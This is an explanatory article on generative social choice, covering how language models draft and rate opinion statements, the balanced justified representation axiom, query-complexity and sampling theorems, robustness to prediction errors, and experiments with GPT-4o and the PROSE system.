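# Generative social choice with large language models

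## The problem, the framework and what counts as a representative slate

Generative social choice is a method for groups to answer open-ended questions. Participants write their views on a topic, such as how society should deal with abortion. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it, drafts statements and predicts how strongly each participant would agree with each one. A voting algorithm then picks a short list of statements, called the slate, that represents views in proportion to how many participants hold them. *Generative Social Choice* by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and its name.

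The parent field, social choice theory, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It usually starts with a short list of alternatives, such as the candidates in an election, and a set of voters who rank or approve them. Voters therefore cannot choose an option that isn't on the list. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, an example from Fish and colleagues, voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate arrangement might have had much wider support, but nobody could tell from the votes whether it did. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, offers far more combinations, but only of projects that somebody has already proposed.

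A language model can write the missing options, but participants have not voted on them. The model therefore also predicts how each participant would judge a statement they have never seen, based on the opinions, values or criteria they have described in ordinary language. Researchers in "virtual democracy" had already trained older machine-learning systems on the preferences of stakeholders in kidney exchanges and food rescue, and used the predicted preferences to decide new cases. Those systems worked with fixed sets of alternatives. Generative social choice is new in that it combines prediction with the writing of new options.

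Fish and colleagues acknowledge that language models and social choice theory are an unlikely combination. The theory relies on proofs that hold for every possible electorate, while nobody can prove much about what a language model will output. Their framework therefore has two parts. In the first, the designer assumes an oracle that always answers certain well-defined requests correctly (perfect queries) and proves that a voting process with access to the oracle gives a representative result. In the second, the designer implements the same requests with a real model and measures how good the answers are. Designers can use the proofs to decide which abilities are worth testing, and the test results to decide which abilities a proof may reasonably assume.

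Fish and colleagues call the theorems "future-proof", since better models will come closer to the oracle. This is fair in that the theorems don't depend on any particular model. But they assume perfect answers to queries, and working out how far a slate falls short when the answers are slightly wrong is a separate mathematical problem.

### Two queries

There are *n* participants, and the slate has room for *k* statements. Participant *i* has a utility *u*ᵢ(*a*) for every possible statement *a*, which measures how well *a* captures that participant's view and in practice is a rating. The set of possible statements includes every well-formed text on the topic and may be infinite. The voting process starts with only the list of participants and the number *k*, and has to get all other information through two kinds of query.

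The discriminative query, DISC(*i*, *a*), returns *u*ᵢ(*a*): one participant's rating of one statement. The generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), takes a group *S* of participants and a whole number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest utility within the group is as large as possible. In symbols,

GEN(*S*, *r*) = argmax over all statements *a* of max₍ᵣ₎ { *u*ᵢ(*a*) : *i* in *S* },

where max₍ᵣ₎ picks out the *r*-th largest number in a set.

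The number *r* sets how broadly the new statement must appeal. Imagine three participants and only three possible statements. The first gets ratings of 6, 1 and 0, the second 5, 5 and 1, and the third 3, 3 and 3. With *r* = 1 the query returns the first statement, which suits one person perfectly. With *r* = 2 it returns the second, because its second-highest rating is 5, compared with 1 and 3 for the others. With *r* = 3 it compares the lowest ratings and returns the third statement, which is bland but has no rating below 3. To build a slate, the algorithm mostly needs values of *r* near *n*/*k*, the number of people each statement should represent. Fish and colleagues also write *t*-GEN for a version that accepts groups of at most *t* people, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

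GEN must find the best of all possible texts, judged by the private opinions of a whole group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes this kind of optimising query as much harder to implement than the generative query it uses, which draws a random statement from a fixed source, such as a model's output for a given prompt.

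### Several statements instead of one

Other systems that collect opinions in free text are roughly of two kinds, and the method borrows from both. The first kind selects among statements that users wrote. On Polis, an online platform for large discussions, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Chooi and colleagues describe its ranking as "bridging", which favours statements with high approval in every cluster of users. Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, treat selecting statements as electing a committee, where the statements are candidates, agreement is an approval vote, and the winning list should represent the voters proportionally. Their main difficulty was that each user votes on only a few of the statements. Fish and colleagues use this election model but add statements that no user wrote, and they allow degrees of agreement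 rather than only yes or no.

The other line of work generates text and looks for a single statement that everyone can accept. Bakker and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further for one purpose) to write a consensus statement for a small group from its members' written opinions. Separate models predicted how much each member would like a draft, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for the group. Fish and colleagues name this paper as an inspiration.

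Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the best-known system of this type, the Habermas machine. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, a fine-tuned model drafts 16 statements, a second model ranks them on behalf of each group member, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. The members themselves then rank four winners chosen this way, and the Schulze method picks the final text. In the trials, groups that used the machine moved towards a common position.

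Choosing a single statement by the Schulze method leaves minorities unprotected. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one summary that insults a minority. The Schulze method ignores how many copies of an option there are, so the insulting summary wins if a slight majority prefers it. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but this was an average over their experiments and doesn't guarantee influence for any particular group. Chooi's co-authors include Gölz and Procaccia, who also co-wrote *Generative Social Choice*, and David Parkes, who also co-wrote the Habermas machine paper.

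Generative social choice avoids the difficulty by returning several statements, which may contradict one another. A large enough minority gets its own statement, which its opponents don't have to endorse. The slate summarises what the participants think and in what proportions, but if the group has to adopt one policy, somebody still has to choose it.

### When a slate is representative

With *n* participants and *k* places on the slate, each place corresponds to *n*/*k* people. If 100 people share a slate of five, any 20 of them who agree on something have a fair claim to one statement. Aziz and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a rule for committee elections called justified representation (JR), which applies when participants approve or disapprove of each statement. A slate satisfies JR if, in every group of at least *n*/*k* participants who all approve some common statement, at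 least one member approves a statement on the slate.

JR is a low bar. In the first of two small examples from Fish and colleagues, three participants need a slate of three statements, and 1 marks approval:

| | *a* | *a*′ | *b* | *b*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slate {*a*, *b*, *b*′} satisfies JR because every participant approves a statement on it. Participants 1 and 2 approve *a*, and participant 3 approves *b*. But participants 1 and 2 make up two thirds of the group and approve only one of the three statements. Under JR, a person counts as represented once they approve one statement on the slate, however many others share that statement.

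The standard fix is extended justified representation (EJR), which entitles larger groups to more statements. For every whole number ℓ, if at least ℓ·*n*/*k* participants all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of those participants must approve ℓ or more statements on the slate. JR is the case ℓ = 1. In the example, participants 1 and 2 form a large enough group to claim two statements, and they both approve the same two, so EJR excludes the lopsided slate.

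For graded utilities, EJR adds up what a participant gets from all the statements on the slate. That makes sense for a parliament, where a voter may gain from every additional like-minded member. It makes less sense for statements of opinion, as the second example shows. Here two participants need a slate of two:

| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b* | *b*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
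| Participant 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Statement *a*₁ fits participant 1 closely, *a*₂ fits participant 2, and *b* and *b*′ are vaguer statements that both participants find tolerable. The slate {*a*₁, *a*₂} gives each person a total of 3, while {*b*, *b*′} gives each a total of 4. EJR therefore rejects the accurate pair in favour of the vague one. Fish and colleagues think the accurate pair is better, and for a summary of opinions they are surely right, because two half-fitting descriptions of a person's view do not add up to a good one. Changing EJR to count only each participant's favourite statement would not be enough, because the modified rule would again allow the lopsided slate from the first example.

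Their own rule, balanced justified representation (BJR), keeps the idea that one statement represents each person and limits how many people a statement may represent. A slate satisfies BJR if there is some way of matching every participant *i* to one statement ω(*i*) on it, with *n*/*k* participants per statement (rounded up or down where the division is uneven), such that no coalition *S*, statement *a* and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

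1. *S* has at least *n*/*k* members.
2. Every member of *S* has a utility of at least θ for *a*.
3. Every member of *S* has a utility below θ for the statement matched to them.

In the first example, each statement must be assigned to exactly one participant. Under {*a*, *b*, *b*′}, participant 1 or 2 is assigned *b* or *b*′, which has no value to either of them. Since *n*/*k* is 1, that participant alone is a coalition with a valid complaint. In the second example, only {*a*₁, *a*₂} satisfies the rule.

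Under BJR, a coalition loses its complaint as soon as one member is well served, but the rule applies to every coalition at once, so it protects more than one member of a large group. Suppose there are 100 participants and a slate of five statements, and 60 of the participants would all rate some statement at 5 or better. If 20 of those 60 were matched to statements they rate below 5, they would form a coalition that breaks the rule. So at most 19 can be in that position, and at least 41 of the 60 are matched to a statement they rate at 5 or better. The statement *a* in the definition can be any possible text, including one that neither the participants nor the model ever wrote.

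Without the shared threshold θ, a coalition of *n*/*k* people could object whenever all of them preferred some other statement to their own, and in some electorates no slate would survive that test. Fish and colleagues give an example with six participants, who form two separate trios, each with three statements of its own. The slate has three places, so one trio gets at most one of its statements. Within a trio, participant 1 rates *a* at 2 and *c* at 1, participant 2 rates *b* at 2 and *a* at 1, and participant 3 rates *c* at 2 and *b* at 1. If only *a* is on the slate, participants 2 and 3 both prefer *b*. If only *b* is on it, participants 3 and 1 prefer *c*, and if only *c* is on it, participants 1 and 2 prefer *a*. BJR does not count the first of these objections, because the highest threshold that both participants' ratings of *b* meet is 1, and participant 2 already gets 1 from *a*.

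BJR implies JR, but it neither implies EJR nor follows from it, even when participants only approve or disapprove. The example showing that BJR does not imply EJR also exposes a weakness of BJR. Suppose a slate of four statements must represent six participants, so that *n*/*k* is 1.5. Participants 1, 2 and 3 all approve *a* and *a*′, the first two also approve a third statement *a*⁻, and the other three participants each approve one statement of their own. The slate of *a*⁻ and those three individual statements satisfies BJR because only participant 3 approves none of it, and one person is less than 1.5. EJR forbids this slate because half of the participants agree on two statements but get only one of the four places.

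A slate can also satisfy EJR but fail BJR. Suppose eight participants need four statements. The first four approve *a*, the last four approve *b*, and *a*′ and *b*′ have one supporter each, participants 1 and 5. Every pair of participants also has a statement that only those two approve. The slate {*a*, *a*′, *b*, *b*′} satisfies EJR. However, a balanced matching must assign two people to each statement, so *a*′ and *b*′ each get at least one person who does not approve it. Two such people, one from each statement, would both prefer the statement that only they approve, and because *n*/*k* = 2, they are a large enough group to violate BJR. Choosing BJR is thus a judgement about what a slate of opinions is for, and a reader who cares more about how many statements a large bloc receives could reasonably prefer EJR.

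### Versions and authorship

The first version of the paper, from September 2023, did not have this rule. Participants could only approve or disapprove of statements, and the goal was to satisfy JR and EJR. EJR may entitle the same people to several statements, so its algorithm needed a generative query with a list of statements to avoid. GPT-4, the OpenAI model used for that version, handled this query badly. Its new statements often meant nearly the same as those on the list, and their predicted approval did not drop as the list grew, although truly different statements should eventually have become less popular.

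The November 2023 version introduced BJR and graded utilities, and added a survey of US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. OpenAI supported the survey through its grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI. "Generative Social Choice" defends BJR with the two tables above, not with the trouble encountered with GPT-4, but the new rule also has a practical advantage because its algorithm needs no list of statements to avoid. The third version, from March 2025, reports an August 2024 survey on abortion that used the newer model GPT-4o.

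The paper lists its seven authors alphabetically: Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. This order doesn't show who did what, and neither does the author list on a personal web page that puts Shapira, a Harvard graduate student advised by Procaccia, first. *Generative Social Choice* by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) takes up one page in the proceedings of EC 2024, an economics and computation conference held in New Haven that July. A full journal version followed in 2026. Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*, places it in volume 73, issue 2 of the *Journal of the ACM*, at 52 pages, and the bibliography *Shapira, Itai* on Parkes's Harvard site gives the same volume and issue.

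## What is proved about the slate, with perfect and with imperfect answers

Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure, Process 1, always produces a slate that satisfies BJR if all queries are perfect. It keeps a pool of participants who do not yet have a statement. At first the pool contains everyone, and the process then repeats the same round *k* times:

1. Use the generative query to find the statement whose (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating within the pool is greatest.
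2. Add this statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to get everyone's rating of it. Match the statement to the *n*/*k* people in the pool who rate it highest, and remove them.

If *n*/*k* is not a whole number, the early rounds each remove one more person than the later ones. With 100 participants and five statements, the process needs five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones (100 in the first round, then 80, 60, 40 and 20).

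Suppose six participants need a slate of two statements, so that each statement represents three people, and only three statements are possible:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| *C* | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, *A* has the best third-highest rating, so the process adds it to the slate and removes participants 1, 2 and 3. Among the remaining three participants, the third-highest rating is 0 for *A*, 4 for *B* and 3 for *C*. The process therefore adds *B*, and every participant rates at least one statement on the slate at 4 or higher.

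Picking the two statements with the highest average ratings would give a different slate, {*A*, *C*}, since *A* and *C* both average 3 and *B* averages slightly less. That slate fails BJR. Three participants are enough to claim a place on the slate, and participants 4, 5 and 6 all rate *B* at 4 or higher. None of them rates *A* or *C* above 3, so the slate fails however participants are matched to statements.

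The general proof starts with any coalition of at least *n*/*k* participants who all rate some statement *a* at θ or higher. Everyone eventually leaves the pool. At the start of the round in which the first coalition member leaves, the whole coalition is still in the pool, so the (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating of *a* is at least θ. The generative query then returns a statement whose (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating is at least θ. The process removes the *n*/*k* people who rate this statement highest, and all of them, including the coalition member, rate it at θ or higher. The coalition has a complaint under BJR only if every member rates their assigned statement below θ, so it has none.

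The argument follows the one Aziz and colleagues used to show that a simpler rule for yes-or-no votes satisfies JR. Only the order of the ratings matters, so replacing the 0 to 6 scale with any other increasing set of numbers would not change the slate. But the process compares ratings across participants, so it treats one person's 5 as equal to another's.

### Queries that cover only some participants

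The first generative query in Process 1 covers every participant. To answer it, a language model would need enough information about each person to predict their ratings, which can easily take hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o, the model used in the 2024 abortion survey, accepts at most 128,000 tokens. Fish and colleagues therefore studied what a process can guarantee if each generative query covers only a limited number of participants.

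If each query can cover at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) participants, no process can guarantee even JR, no matter how many queries it makes (Proposition 3). For 100 participants and five statements, this limit is 16. The proof constructs a population in which everyone approves one popular statement, but every group of up to 16 people also has a niche statement that only its members approve. A query about 16 people can correctly return their niche statement, because no other statement has more support among them. The queries may therefore never return the popular statement. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 or more approve nothing on the slate, though they all approve the popular statement. Fish and colleagues call this effect overshadowing.

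Queries that cover *n*/*k* people are enough in principle. The process can run a query on every possible group of that size, then use discriminative queries to find the answer that does best in the whole pool. But this is impractical, because 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20.

Theorem 5 shows that even if each generative query may cover up to an eighth of the participants, no process can guarantee JR with fewer than (2/*k*)·e^(*n*/(12*k*)) queries. For slates of two to six statements, this adds nothing to Proposition 3, because an eighth is already below that proposition's limit. For longer slates, the bound can be very large. With 2,400 participants and ten statements, a process needs about 97 million queries, even though each query may cover 300 people, more than the 240 whom each statement has to represent. With 100 participants and ten statements, the formula gives less than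 one query, so the theorem places no restriction on a group of that size.

The proof again uses overshadowing, but with a random population. A process that happened to ask about the right groups could easily handle any single population, so Fish and colleagues fix the process first. For 2,400 people, they then assign each person one of five colours at random. The roughly 480 people of each colour all approve a popular statement, and every set of 120 people also has niche statements of its own. A query about 300 people includes about 60 of each colour, so a niche statement with 120 supporters among them beats every popular one. A query could return a popular statement only if it included at least 120 people of one colour, which is very unlikely. Ten niche statements satisfy at most 1,200 people. The remaining 1,200 or more are divided among five colours, so at least 240 of them have the same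 colour and a valid complaint.

### Random samples

In these populations, every small group has a statement that its members like and nobody else does. Fish and colleagues consider this implausible for real opinions. They measure how complicated opinions are with the VC dimension, a concept from the theory of machine learning. It is the largest number *d* for which some set of *d* participants can be split by statements in every possible way. That is, for each subset of these participants, there is a statement and a threshold such that its members rate the statement at or above the threshold and the rest of the *d* participants rate it below.

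Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people rate a statement lower the further it is from their own position. Given two people, a statement can appeal to both, to either one alone, or to neither. With three people, no statement can appeal to the outer two but not the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If opinions vary in three dimensions, the VC dimension is 4.

When the VC dimension is finite, the generative queries can use random samples instead of the full pool. In each round, Process 2 draws a new sample from all participants and runs the generative query on the sampled people who are still in the pool. The discriminative queries cover the whole pool. In a large enough sample, the share of supporters is close to the true share for every statement and every threshold at once, and Process 2 lowers its targets to allow for the remaining error. With five statements, the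 generative query is for a statement with broad appeal to 19% of the sample instead of 20%, and each round removes 18% of all participants, which leaves 10% at the end. They are too few to form a coalition by themselves, and they fill the free places in the matching.

Theorem 6 states that this process satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of

*k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)).

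The number of participants, *n*, doesn't appear in this formula, so a country doesn't need a larger sample than a city. Fish and colleagues conclude that the process can scale to a national audience even if the language model can read only a limited amount of text.

The formula requires a large sample even for a short slate. For five statements, *k*⁴ is 625, and with *d* = 4 and a 5% risk of failure the expression comes to about 5,400 people. The proof multiplies this by 16 and by an unspecified constant that must be well above 1, so the required sample is more than 86,000 people. At only 100 tokens each, their descriptions would fill GPT-4o's limit 67 times. Real opinions may also have a much higher VC dimension than 4. The general upper bound that Fish and colleagues give is about 20 for each word of a statement, or 1,000 for 50 words. Much smaller samples may work in practice, but the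 theorem doesn't show that they do.

The fourth power also appears in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), which studies ordinary committee elections with a fixed list of *m* candidates. In that setting, the sample size sufficient for EJR+, a stronger version of EJR, grows with *k*⁴ and the logarithm of *m*. This is again an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer people.

### Word budgets and wrong answers

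All of these theorems assume perfect queries. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) dropped this assumption in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a budget of *B* words for the whole slate, so the process determines how many statements to include. Longer statements must represent more people. If 100 participants share 200 words, a 40-word statement uses a fifth of the budget and must represent 20 people, while a 10-word statement must represent five.

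Their rule, cBJR, applies BJR to these varying group sizes. A coalition can object that a statement is missing only if the coalition is large enough for a statement of that length. Suppose nine out of ten participants hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite. Without the balanced matching, a slate of two equally short statements, one for each side, would be acceptable. Under cBJR, nine tenths of the words must go to the majority view.

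Boehmer and colleagues also prove that cBJR implies a version of EJR if any two statements can be combined into one that gives everyone at least the sum of their utilities for the two. This assumption is hard to accept because it cannot hold for all statements on a scale with a top rating, where two top-rated statements would have to combine into one rated higher. It also conflicts with the case for BJR, which includes an objection to adding utilities in this way.

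The new process needs a different generative query from Process 1, which fixes the number of supporters and looks for the highest rating they can all reach. The new query fixes a rating level and a maximum length, and returns the statement that the most people rate at that level or higher. The new process starts at the top rating and tries every word limit that the remaining budget allows. When a statement has enough supporters for its length, the process adds it and removes the required number of supporters. When it finds no more such statements, it moves down a level.

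Four numbers describe how wrong the answers may be:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating, measured in rating levels.
- γ is the share of supporters that the generated statement keeps. If the best statement has 50 supporters and γ is 0.8, the generated one has at least 40.
- δ is the number of levels by which those supporters' ratings may fall short of the level in the query.
- μ allows for a model that searches only among shorter texts than the limit permits. With μ = 0.9 and a limit of 50 words, the generated statement only has to compete with statements of up to 45 words. Boehmer and colleagues added this number because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

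Perfect queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1. In general, the process satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. The first number is how many levels of utility a coalition may lose before it has a valid complaint, and the second is how many times larger than usual the coalition must be. The rating error β counts twice because the process may underrate the support for a good statement and add it only at a lower level, and it may also match people to a statement they like less than predicted.

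Suppose that β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9. The loss is then up to 2 + 1 = 3 levels, and coalitions must be 1/0.72, or about 1.39, times larger. In the example with 100 participants and 200 words, a coalition that wants a 40-word statement now needs 28 members instead of 20. If all 28 would rate that statement at 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, at least one of them gets a statement they rate at 3 or higher. If they would rate it at only 4, the guaranteed rating is 1, which every statement gets at minimum. With β = 2, no coalition would be guaranteed more than a 1 on this scale.

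The process doesn't require the sizes of the errors to be known, but it needs many more queries than a process for perfect answers. With perfect answers, the process only needs to try at most *n* different word limits and request statements at the current rating level. This faster version can fail completely if predicted ratings are wrong. The generative query may find a statement that many people rate exactly at the current level, while the discriminative query places all of them just below it. The process then rejects one good statement after another, and everyone may end up with a statement they give the lowest rating. The slower version therefore also requests statements at all higher levels, which leaves a margin for such errors.

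No other process can do much better with equally poor answers. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the utility loss of 2β + δ is the best possible, even if all statements have the same length. For coalition size, there is a small gap between the factor their process achieves and the proven limit. With γ = 0.8, μ = 0.9 and five statements on the slate, their process achieves a factor of 1.39, and no process can guarantee 1.11. With 20 statements the limit is 1.31, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate grows. A modified process closes the gap if all statements have the same length and the designer knows γ and μ.

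These are worst-case results. Boehmer and colleagues also simulated populations of 60 people with random positions on five issues, and added errors to the answers. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the slower version still violated the exact form of cBJR in 45 of 100 populations, and the faster one in 65. Utilities could range from −7.5 to 12.5, so an error of one level was fairly small. Exact proportionality is therefore easy to lose, but the violations stayed well within the theoretical bound.

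Applying the bound to a real language model is difficult because β is the largest error for any participant and any statement, while testers usually report an average. A model that is right nine times out of ten and wrong by five levels the tenth time has an average error of half a level, but its β is 5. Errors can also matter more in the process than in a random test, because the process chooses the statement with the most predicted supporters from many candidates and so tends to favour statements whose support the model overestimates. Measuring γ is harder still, since the tester would have to know the best of all possible statements.

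### Representation with fewer model calls

Generative queries take many calls to a language model, which is too slow for a chatbot whose user is waiting for an answer. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called simulation-augmented generation for such chatbots. When a user asks a contentious question, the system chooses a suitable population, such as the residents of the user's country, and asks simulated members for their views. It then combines the replies into one answer and shows whom it consulted.

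*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the process fast enough by replacing the search for the best possible statement with a choice among simulated people. A small model first predicts roughly where each person's reply would lie in a space where similar opinions are close together. Each person starts with one vote, and a circle grows around every predicted reply at the same speed. As soon as the people inside a circle have *n*/*k* votes left between them, the method selects the person at its centre and deducts those votes. Only the *k* selected people have to write a full reply.

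Unlike BJR, this guarantee lets larger groups claim several replies, as EJR does. But a group can complain only about a missing reply that one of the simulated people would give, whereas BJR covers every possible text.

Kraiczy and colleagues also prove that a random sample of simulated people can stand in for a far larger population. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the population, but groups must be somewhat larger to have a claim. For eight billion people and ten replies, they calculate a sample of roughly 9,000 if groups must be larger by 3% of the population and the risk of failure is 5%. Their formula gives about 16,000 for these values, and 9,000 only if the 3% is raised to 4%.

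Errors weaken this guarantee too. The theory measures disagreement as an angle. If every member of a large enough group is within β degrees of some reply (β here is not the rating error above), the method guarantees at least one member a reply within β + 2α + 4η degrees, where α is the largest gap between a person's view and their simulated reply, and η is the largest error of the small model. If all three are 10 degrees, the guaranteed distance is 70. On the theory's scale, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, every member agrees with the original reply at 0.98 or better, but the method guarantees agreement of only 0.34 for at least one member.

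In two tests, the method satisfied the representation rule more often than random selection or a standard clustering method at every slate size from three to ten replies. One test simulated 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on the opinion platform Remesh, and the other simulated users of a Reddit forum for personal advice. The success rate fell as the number of replies rose, probably because smaller groups are then entitled to representation and prediction errors affect them more. Both tests measured how well the selected replies represented the other simulated replies, but neither compared the selected replies with the real people's views.

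## How language models answer the queries, and how accurately

The theorems do not establish how good a real model's answers are. Fish and colleagues measured this for GPT-4o with data from their August 2024 survey on abortion, in which 100 US residents spent a median of 26 minutes answering open questions about their views. Participants also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings. GPT-4o had written the examples without seeing any participant's answers.

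### Predicting one person's rating

For the discriminative query, the prompt is an unfinished survey. It lists the participant's free-text answers, then the example statements with the participant's ratings and explanations, and ends with a new statement whose rating GPT-4o has to fill in. The system takes the probability the model assigns to each rating from 0 to 6 and calculates the expected value. If 4 has a probability of 60% and 5 has 40%, the predicted rating is 4.4. Fractional predictions produce fewer ties when the process decides which participants a statement should represent.

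To test the predictor, Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's five ratings and left the other four in the prompt. They repeated this for every participant and statement, which gave 500 predictions with an average error of 0.93 points. Since the process depends only on the order of the ratings, they also checked whether the predictions had the same order as the true ratings, for all pairs whose true ratings differed. The order matched for 86.7% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and was rarely wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

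A predictor could do well on this test by recognising popular statements or generous raters. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of ratings of the same statement, where accuracy was 83.3%, and with pairs of ratings by the same participant, where it was 87.4%. The 83.3% is the most useful of these figures because in each round the process ranks different people by their rating of one statement.

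The test was fairly favourable to the model. Four ratings on the same topic give strong hints about the fifth, especially on abortion, where someone who fully agrees with a pro-choice statement is unlikely to agree with a pro-life one. The five statements were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure the errors that come from picking the best-scoring of many drafts.

### Writing a statement for a group

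Fish and colleagues also first tried to answer the generative query with a single prompt. They gave GPT-4o a summary of each participant's views and asked for a statement whose *r*-th highest rating would be as high as possible, where *r* is the number of people the statement had to satisfy. The statements changed too little when *r* changed. The query requires finding *r* people who could agree on something and then writing a statement for them. When the prompt told GPT-4o to do these in order, it wrote good statements but was poor at finding like-minded people.

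The final version leaves the grouping to a conventional algorithm:

1. The system picks 50 points at random from the summaries, and GPT-4o rates how strongly each participant agrees with each point. These ratings place every participant in a 50-dimensional space.
2. Clustering algorithms form groups of people who are close together in this space. With 100 participants and five places on the slate, the first round has five clusters of 20. The system adds two groups of five and two of ten, each made up of a random participant and their nearest neighbours, because smaller groups should lead to more specific statements.
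3. For each group, GPT-4o lists shared themes and disagreements, decides what to include, and writes a statement in the first person. The prompt tells it to make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.
4. The rating predictor scores every draft for everyone still in the pool, and the system keeps the draft with the highest *r*-th rating. Unused drafts from earlier rounds remain in the running.

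This adds up to nine drafts in the first round and 35 over all five rounds. Scoring them takes about 2,300 predicted ratings, compared with 300 if the generative query were perfect.

To test the writing step, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had GPT-4o draft statements for each group. They compared these drafts with the four members' own summaries of their views, scoring each statement by the lowest rating that the predictor estimated for any of the four. A single draft scored higher than all four members' statements in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four drafts did so in 79.0%. If the drafts were no better than the members' statements, these figures would be 20% and 50%, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts.

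The predictor, rather than participants, rated all of these drafts. It also chose the best of the four, so an error in a draft's favour makes that draft more likely to be chosen and also raises its score. The experiment imitates one by Bakker and colleagues, which used people's real ratings. Participants in that study preferred the model's statements to those of their peers 78% of the time. The closest figure for GPT-4o is 87.2%, but it comes from predicted ratings, and the two studies also differ in their topics and in how they selected drafts.

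Fish and colleagues also tested the whole generative query on 50 random samples of 80 of the 100 participants, each time looking for a statement that at least 20 of the 80 would rate highly. In about half of the samples, a single draft written for ten neighbouring participants got a nearly perfect predicted score. Some single drafts scored poorly, but the best of four almost always came close to the maximum. The procedure is therefore good at finding statements that the predictor rates highly, but how much people would like them depends on the predictor's accuracy.

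### PROSE

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which Boehmer and colleagues built with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, runs the process designed to achieve cBJR. It needs only some text from each participant, such as a product review, and a word budget, whereas the 2024 system needs a purpose-built survey with rated examples.

Without rated examples to guide it, GPT-4o tended to favour short, generic statements. PROSE therefore asks for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the person would agree with the statement, and specificity measures how much of the detail in the person's text the statement contains. The predicted rating is

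agreement − (6 − specificity)/5,

so a completely vague statement loses one point. To write statements, PROSE groups people in several ways, as the 2024 system does, but matches the size of the group to the length of the statement.

Boehmer and colleagues say that PROSE needs no tuning for each dataset, although they changed two settings between the two data sources in their experiments, the minimum statement length and the list of word limits. To save money, PROSE tries only 12 or 17 word limits rather than every possible one, so the guarantee for imperfect answers doesn't strictly apply to it.

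Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Three contained 80 patient reviews each, two about a birth control pill and one about an obesity drug, and each had a budget of 160 words. The researchers controlled the mix of positive and negative reviews, because over 70% of the original obesity reviews gave the drug 9 or 10 out of 10. The fourth dataset, with a budget of 164 words, contained comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, in a Polis discussion on how to improve their city.

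PROSE was compared with four other methods. One was a direct prompt that gave GPT-4o all the texts and asked for a proportional slate, and another was the same prompt without the texts. A clustering method divided people into groups and wrote one statement per group, with a length proportional to the group's size. The last was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length, as in the original framework. The table shows the mean score of people's assigned statements, on a scale from 1 to 6, followed by the share of tested drafts that revealed a cBJR violation.

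| | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Direct prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
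| Direct prompt without texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest mean and the fewest violations on every dataset. Of the 16 differences in means, 14 are statistically significant at *p* < 0.05, and 10 would remain so after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The two that are not significant both concern the obesity drug. On that dataset, the slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15, while the slate it wrote after reading all of them scored 2.75. For a familiar topic with an artificially balanced mix of opinions, a model can apparently predict much of what people will say.

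The scores again come from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the texts. Boehmer and colleagues used a separate scoring prompt that makes the model list what a statement omits or contradicts before giving a number. On its scale, 3 means that the statement captures most of a person's view with some omissions or contradictions, and 4 means that it captures about two thirds of the details.

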